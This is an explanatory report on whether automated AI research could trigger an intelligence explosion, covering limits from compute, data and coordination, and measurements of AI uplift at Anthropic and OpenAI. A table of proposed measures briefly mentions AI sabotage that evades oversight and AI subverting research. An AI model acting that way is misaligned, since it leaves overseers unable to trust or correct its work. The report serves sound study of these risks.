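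In the 16 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that raised possible constraints, compute came up in 11 and data in 5. Some interviewees saw compute as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

### Algorithms that need large models

Small experiments can also miss the most important improvements. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together they were worth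 a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual gains. Even counting improvements they knew only from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Much of the rest seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. The *Transformer*, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute levels of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

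Algorithms like these pay off only if compute keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute. If AI progress works even partly like this, automated researchers could find excellent algorithms that barely improve the models their developer has enough compute to train.

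Compute may not limit the speed-up soon, because leading developers already train at large scale and add chips every year. But obstacles such as local opposition can slow that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could relieve a compute shortage by improving chip technology and production, so an intelligence explosion could still happen if software improvements alone were not enough. That feedback loop would be slower than one based on software alone, because it depends on factories.

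The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the models Gundlach and colleagues tested, the largest of which had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers). But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale even among these tiny models. Agents might therefore need little compute to recognize algorithms whose advantage grows this way, if they test each idea at several small sizes and look at the trend. Their task would be harder than it was for Gundlach and colleagues, who already knew which design had won.

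### The length of training runs

More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because each step adjusts the model that the next step starts from. Trammell (2026) calls this *serial depth* in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra compute lets a developer run more experiments at once, but shortening each one past that point takes better technology, such as faster chips.

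A large training run can take three months or more, which could considerably slow the feedback loop in automated AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might repeatedly improve the same model after its initial training instead of starting again. More efficient algorithms would also help. If training efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, a model that takes three months to train today would take about three weeks to train nine months from now. But a developer that uses the whole gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model.

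Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much the time needed to train models would slow an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* treats training time as a reason to expect an explosion to take months, not one night.

### Data for skills that are hard to check

Models can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check their answers, such as math and coding, because they can make many attempts and train on the ones that succeed. Developers increasingly rely on this method because they are running short of internet data. Chan and colleagues say that keeping up even today's pace after 2028 would take more new data than the internet is likely to provide. The method works less well for skills such as running a company, where good decisions may take years to show results.

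Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute over how serious this is. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that AI research requires many skills of this kind, including choosing promising ideas and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin training, and the first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says the work depends on scarce experts and that hurrying it produces "slop."

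Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic because people learn from far less data than models do. A teenager can learn to drive with around 20 hours of practice, so learning much more efficiently than models do now must be possible. If automated researchers discovered how to make models learn that efficiently, the models might need only a little human data in each new field. Davidson also expects developers, who already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, to pay for whatever data they still lack.

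The comparison with people shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long it would take to discover. Reed thinks automated researchers will probably be worst at inventing new approaches. If so, the shortage of data could delay the discovery of efficient learning methods that would end the shortage.

### Tasks that resist automation

Many of the interviewed AI researchers expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out, partly because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Chan and colleagues note some evidence against this view: AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work. But if people still had to choose what to pursue, their time would limit how fast research could go.

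*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for this limit. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do. Here σ measures how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Even with unlimited compute for agents, research effort can't exceed its original level by more than this factor:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
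|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

At σ = 0, every task is indispensable, so when AI takes over 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and get at most ten times as much done. The paper's calculations use σ = 0.61. At that value, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated is so high that a developer would probably run short of compute for agents before reaching it.

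In this model, the ceiling rises as AI learns to do more, so an explosion requires the human share of tasks to keep shrinking fast enough, but not full automation. The paper uses the growing length of software and research tasks that models can complete to estimate how fast that share is shrinking. This gives a return to capability of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), well above the threshold of 1. The return to efficiency, which determines how many agents a fixed set of chips can run, is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they do in 49% of the paper's simulations.

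Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. We would therefore learn more from better measurements of efficiency than from another list of tasks that AI can't do yet. The model leaves out experiment compute, so 49% is probably too high if labor and experiments are complements.

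### How many agents can work at once

Even if AI could do every research task, adding agents would help only if they could divide the work, since two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one. The growth equation implies that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast, but Trammell thinks this is implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design and test improvements over several rounds.

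He proposes that research can absorb only so much labor at a time, and that this limit depends on the tools for dividing and coordinating the work, which he calls *parallelization technology*. If these tools improve at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, r still determines whether progress explodes. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology overall, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

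Agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results, so Trammell expects that replacing people with agents could bring a large one-time gain. But copies also have similar biases, so a thousand of them may pursue the same few ideas. Developers might eventually train agents to think more differently from one another than people do.

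Researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for a fixed period and observing when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, an estimate of r below 1 is evidence against an explosion, but an estimate above 1 isn't enough to predict one.

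### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. According to a later post on the same blog, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last, while further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money.

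Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. A rule of thumb based on benchmark scores would have put that length at around four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If an agent succeeded at each short task 86% of the time and never corrected a mistake, it would complete ten in a row only 22% of the time. But agents can correct some mistakes, and OpenAI later reported that they completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerated how independently agents could do research, but his figures are out of date.

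Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% rise in research effort per ECI point, and we can use it to compare Cunningham's estimate with others. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, each point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineers' reported uplift | 9% | 1.7 |
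| Naam's range, converted | 1.5% to 3% | 5 to 10 |
| Agents' inference at 5% of research spending | 0.75% to 1.5% | 10 to 20 |

Naam's range implies that better AI raised research effort by 27% to 60% over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. That range is plausible as an average for the period, since the engineers' figure is probably too high and the spending-based estimate is probably too low.

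People who expect acceleration can accept that average and still disagree with Naam about the future. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. That feedback can be weak today, while research still depends on people, and become much stronger as agents take over the remaining work.

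The main disagreement is about how quickly ideas will run out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He expects persistent agents to find many easy gains in AI research too. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and show that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last.

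Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. However, *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some skeptics attribute this to compute spending, which has grown even faster.

### Fast progress in work that is easy to check

AI progress could accelerate on well-specified tasks without accelerating elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so agents could become far better at making training more efficient without getting much better at managing a hospital. Broad capabilities would accelerate too if more efficient algorithms kept improving them at the same rate, but a lack of data on messy, practical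 work could prevent this.

Naam expects superhuman AI in formal mathematics and parts of coding, where machines can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers. So he disagrees with people who expect an intelligence explosion mostly about whether such progress would spread to other kinds of work.

If AI agents can speed up only part of AI development, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. If they make that process ten times as efficient, training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even a millionfold improvement would not quite double training efficiency, because the other process would still need as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute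 to test, such as faster inference, and less with new model designs, which take a lot.

A short-lived speed-up could still produce a discovery that removes the limit. For instance, AI agents trying to raise benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from very little data or keeps learning while in use. Either could help models learn the skills that are hardest to teach them today.

Narrow progress could also be enough to destabilize a race. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might become superhuman at hacking and mathematics well before it does so in general. They think this would give society more time to respond, but a rival that feared a cyberattack would have reason to act long before AI could do everything.

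## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much today's models help the people who build them. Cunningham and colleagues based their figure on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helped them. Others have timed people at work, counted lines of code, rated who led each piece of work, or given agents research problems to solve. The results range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because the methods measure different things.

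### Timing people with and without AI

METR ran a controlled trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, and the developers recorded how long each took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

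| Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

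Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Across all ten, AI saves 26% of the time. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most from the trial, it measures a saving of 10%.

Agents also make it harder to record how long a task takes, because a developer can work on something else while an agent runs. METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. It could assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, which would stop them from holding back individual tasks but make even more of them refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same tasks, but these might not resemble the work developers would choose to do. Even a perfect trial with open-source developers would measure only programming, which is one part of AI research.

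### Asking researchers

Surveys are cheaper and can reach people inside AI companies, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build, in one hour, a data dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The task went 20 times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on it, so the project gained little. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress.

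People can misjudge value as well. METR's own employees, who know how badly the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative.

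In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude work they took on only because AI was available. But respondents still had to imagine working without AI, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the true gain somewhat lower.

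OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. It reported median answers of 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A team of 100 that would give up 40 people to keep its agents must expect the remaining 60 to do at least as much with agents as all 100 would without them. Assuming that a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents.

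Thinking about a trade may make people more careful, but none of the 101 respondents had to give anything up. Their answers also overstate uplift, because a team that has reorganized its work around agents would be worse off after losing them than a team that never had them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The poll didn't measure how much the model helped.

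### Counting code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added in May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even if the new code were as good as the old, research would speed up by less than coding does. If a researcher spends half of a project coding and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results, coding ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would double the speed at most. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers began submitting so much code that human review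 became a bottleneck.

In this example, total code output can't more than double either, because each finished project contains the same amount of code as before. But Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its staff must have chosen to write more code for each project. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this choice to estimate uplift. If people divide their time sensibly, they write extra code only when it is worth the time it takes.

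Kwa starts with a formula in which β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

He sets β at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. An eightfold rise in code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and other work. For other values of σ, Kwa also calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code.

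| σ | Speed-up of coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

At σ = 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and many more hours on everything else. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding 23 times as fast. At σ = 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is similar in all three cases partly because the opposing effects almost cancel out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

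The argument's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up important code less than trivial code, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

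Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and output later rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level. But the later growth could have come from code that isn't much needed. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR make things of this kind, including a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. If only three-eighths of Anthropic's code were as valuable as before and the rest were worthless, the formula would give an uplift of 1.7. People may also write more code because doing it with AI is fun.

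Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His argument is good evidence that the gain at Anthropic was substantial. Whether it was above 2 depends on how much of the new code was useful, which Anthropic could check better than anyone outside the company.

### From faster researchers to faster research

Doubling what researchers can do would not double the pace of AI research, because they also need compute. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that the overall speed-up from AI was well below twofold. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but still not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

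Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. The AI safety organization Redwood Research disputes this in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making the researchers' labor about five times as fast would be enough. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall speed-up equals labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, the speed of progress then doubles when labor is about 3.5 times as fast.

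These disagreements matter as much as the uncertainty about uplift itself. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, as in Greenblatt's formula, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll has very different implications:

| Basis | Uplift needed to double progress | Progress at fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 2.1 times as fast |
| Redwood Research's guess | 5 | 1.8 times |
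| AI Futures Project model, as Redwood Research understands it | 8 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's estimate | about 40 | 1.3 times |

Greenblatt's formula also makes the two trades in OpenAI's survey comparable. Losing 40% of headcount would cut a team's output by about a quarter, so agents that make up for that loss would make its research 1.3 times as fast. Losing 30% of compute would cut output by only 15%, which implies research 1.2 times as fast. The two results are fairly close, but both are much lower than the 1.7 times that the headcount answer gives for individual productivity.

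### Rating who leads the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also tries to measure how much of the company's research AI carries out. It uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

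Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic's models assigned these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. These records may omit thinking that people never wrote down, which would make AI's share look too large. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

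The 26% can't be converted directly into a speed-up. Suppose a team has 100 pieces of work and AI takes over 26 of them. If supervision took no time, people could finish the other 74 about 1.35 times as fast as they used to finish all 100. But if people lead the same 74 pieces of work as before, and AI leads 26 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is also 26% even though none of the original work got faster.

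The rise since February may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If much of the work was just below AL4, a slightly better model could have moved a large share of it up to AL4.

### Success on real tasks

OpenAI measures how often agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time needed | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
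|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary widely by type of work. The rates in the next table come from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some categories are broad and may overlap with narrower ones.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
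| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Real tasks are better evidence than most benchmarks, but researchers choose which ones to delegate. If they give agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, agents complete 52% overall at the rates above. If monitoring later makes up 80% of the tasks, the rate rises to 68% with no improvement in the model. The rate could also fall even as agents improve, if researchers give better agents harder work. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may account for some of the improvement since March.

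For the figures in its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. If a third of all tasks were unclear and the measured success rate was 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. People had also helped with more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

These details help explain how OpenAI could say in September that it had built an "automated research intern" while its agents still failed at most long tasks on their own. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern that needs help can still save a researcher time, but the amount depends on how long it takes to notice and correct mistakes, which a success rate doesn't measure.

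### Tests of research ability

Agents do best when someone has already defined the problem and a computer can score the answer. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast.

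In a more open-ended test, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models in Anthropic's products.

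Anthropic has also tested models' research judgment. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This sample favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview might therefore help catch mistakes even if its judgment is no better than researchers' overall.

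OpenAI's researchers say that the most important ideas behind its recent models came mostly from people. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers working on the model's later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

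### Weak evidence and better measures

Companies already use such measurements to judge whether their models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as negative.

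Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents. Even if 19 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, around 15% of their colleagues might disagree. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A survey that finds no full automation doesn't rule out such a speedup. METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Anthropic has since let METR review internal data and interview staff for a separate investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

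Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published two months later by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 measures that companies and outside groups could track:

| Type | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; yearly gains in compute efficiency |
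| Surveys | staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | how researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI subverts research |
| Organization | number and performance of researchers; how compute is divided; compute's share of R&D spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Chan and colleagues expect that companies could fairly easily track headcount, the division of compute, and compute's share of spending, but that checking AI-generated work for defects afterward would take much more effort. They recommend that companies compare safety research with capabilities research, since AI might speed up one more than the other.

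They also argue that the measures are most useful together. For example, compute's share of spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips got more expensive, as they did in early 2026. Headcount would help distinguish the two. Records of how researchers spend their time would also improve Kwa's estimate. If Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, extra code is of little use to them without more of the other work. If they spend 83%, either code can replace much of the other work or they are writing a lot of code they don't need. Checking what the code does would help to tell which.

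## Measuring whether progress has accelerated

If AI speeds up a developer's research, its models should improve faster than they used to. Benchmark scores can show whether they do, without anyone having to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. But scores can also start rising faster for reasons unrelated to research agents.

### How to find a change of slope

A common method is to plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a break:

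score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is the date and t₀ is the date of the break. The score rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c afterward, so progress has sped up by a factor of (b + c) ÷ b. If scores rose by 15 points a year before the break and 29 points a year after it, the factor is about 1.9.

A line with a bend always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust, so a better fit alone doesn't show that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore fits several kinds of curve and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four capability metrics.

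Even then, the bend may not reflect a lasting change in speed. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10 points at once. That year's gain is 25 points, 1.7 times the usual amount, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Researchers need scores from several later models to distinguish such a jump from a steeper slope.

A trend line also contains only scores and dates, so it can't identify a cause. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers bought more chips, expanded reinforcement learning (RL), trained larger models and gave their staff better agents at about the same time. To work out how much the agents contributed, an analyst needs to know how much everything else changed, and the companies haven't published most of that information. Every leading developer has used agents, so there is none without them to compare against.

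### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress had already sped up in 2024, before agents were much use in research. The best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, grew 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to developers' growing emphasis on RL.

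The size of an acceleration depends a lot on how it is measured. Using a later version of METR's time-horizon benchmark, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate doubled rather than rising 40%. Estimates of the ECI trend also differ. OpenAI puts it at 16.4 points a year and Epoch AI at 14.

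The same post predicted that the time horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer that raises RL from 1% to 50% of its training compute increases its RL compute fiftyfold, even if its total training compute stays the same. After that, RL's share can at most double. Any acceleration from expanding RL's share should therefore fade unless something else sustains it.

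### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR could look for causes because Anthropic let it see internal data. Its staff studied the company's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to determine whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

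In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it received. Each kind of data helps to test a different explanation.

| Data from Anthropic | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | whether capabilities grew faster |
| Training compute in many areas | whether faster growth in compute was the cause |
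| Efficiency of algorithms, inference and data use | whether better methods were the cause |
| Headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances | whether extra people were the cause |
| Spending on agents, amount of code, staff surveys | how much staff used AI and whether it helped |
| Documents on autonomous research | whether AI contributed without people |

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data for the same reason. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR considered them the best-informed people on the subject, but it also needed their help to know what to ask for.

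METR measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the analysis included unreleased systems codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, and another from 2022. Unreleased models show a developer's progress before the public can see it. In its documents, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and later at about 1.7 times. METR's report gives a higher figure, which thezvi attributes to the recent internal models.

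Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgment is less precise than the statistical interval, because the interval reflects only how far scores scatter around the trend lines, and METR also had to consider whether the AECI measures the right things. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader ones. Its staff disagreed, though most of those on the project accepted the estimate of about two. METR found an acceleration this large surprising, because diminishing returns would normally slow progress unless some input grew remarkably fast.

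### From a faster trend to its cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute for each generation of models before October 2025, so the old trend includes the effect of that growth. Training compute would have had to start growing even faster to make the trend steeper. METR's finding is a good reply to skeptics who attribute the acceleration to spending on compute, but it covers only training. Anthropic's total spending could still have accelerated if the extra money went to experiments or agents.

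METR thinks AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate as about 80%. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6 times.

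The 80% applies to October 2026, not to the whole period since the break. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found such reports hard to interpret, but judged the surveys and interviews consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.

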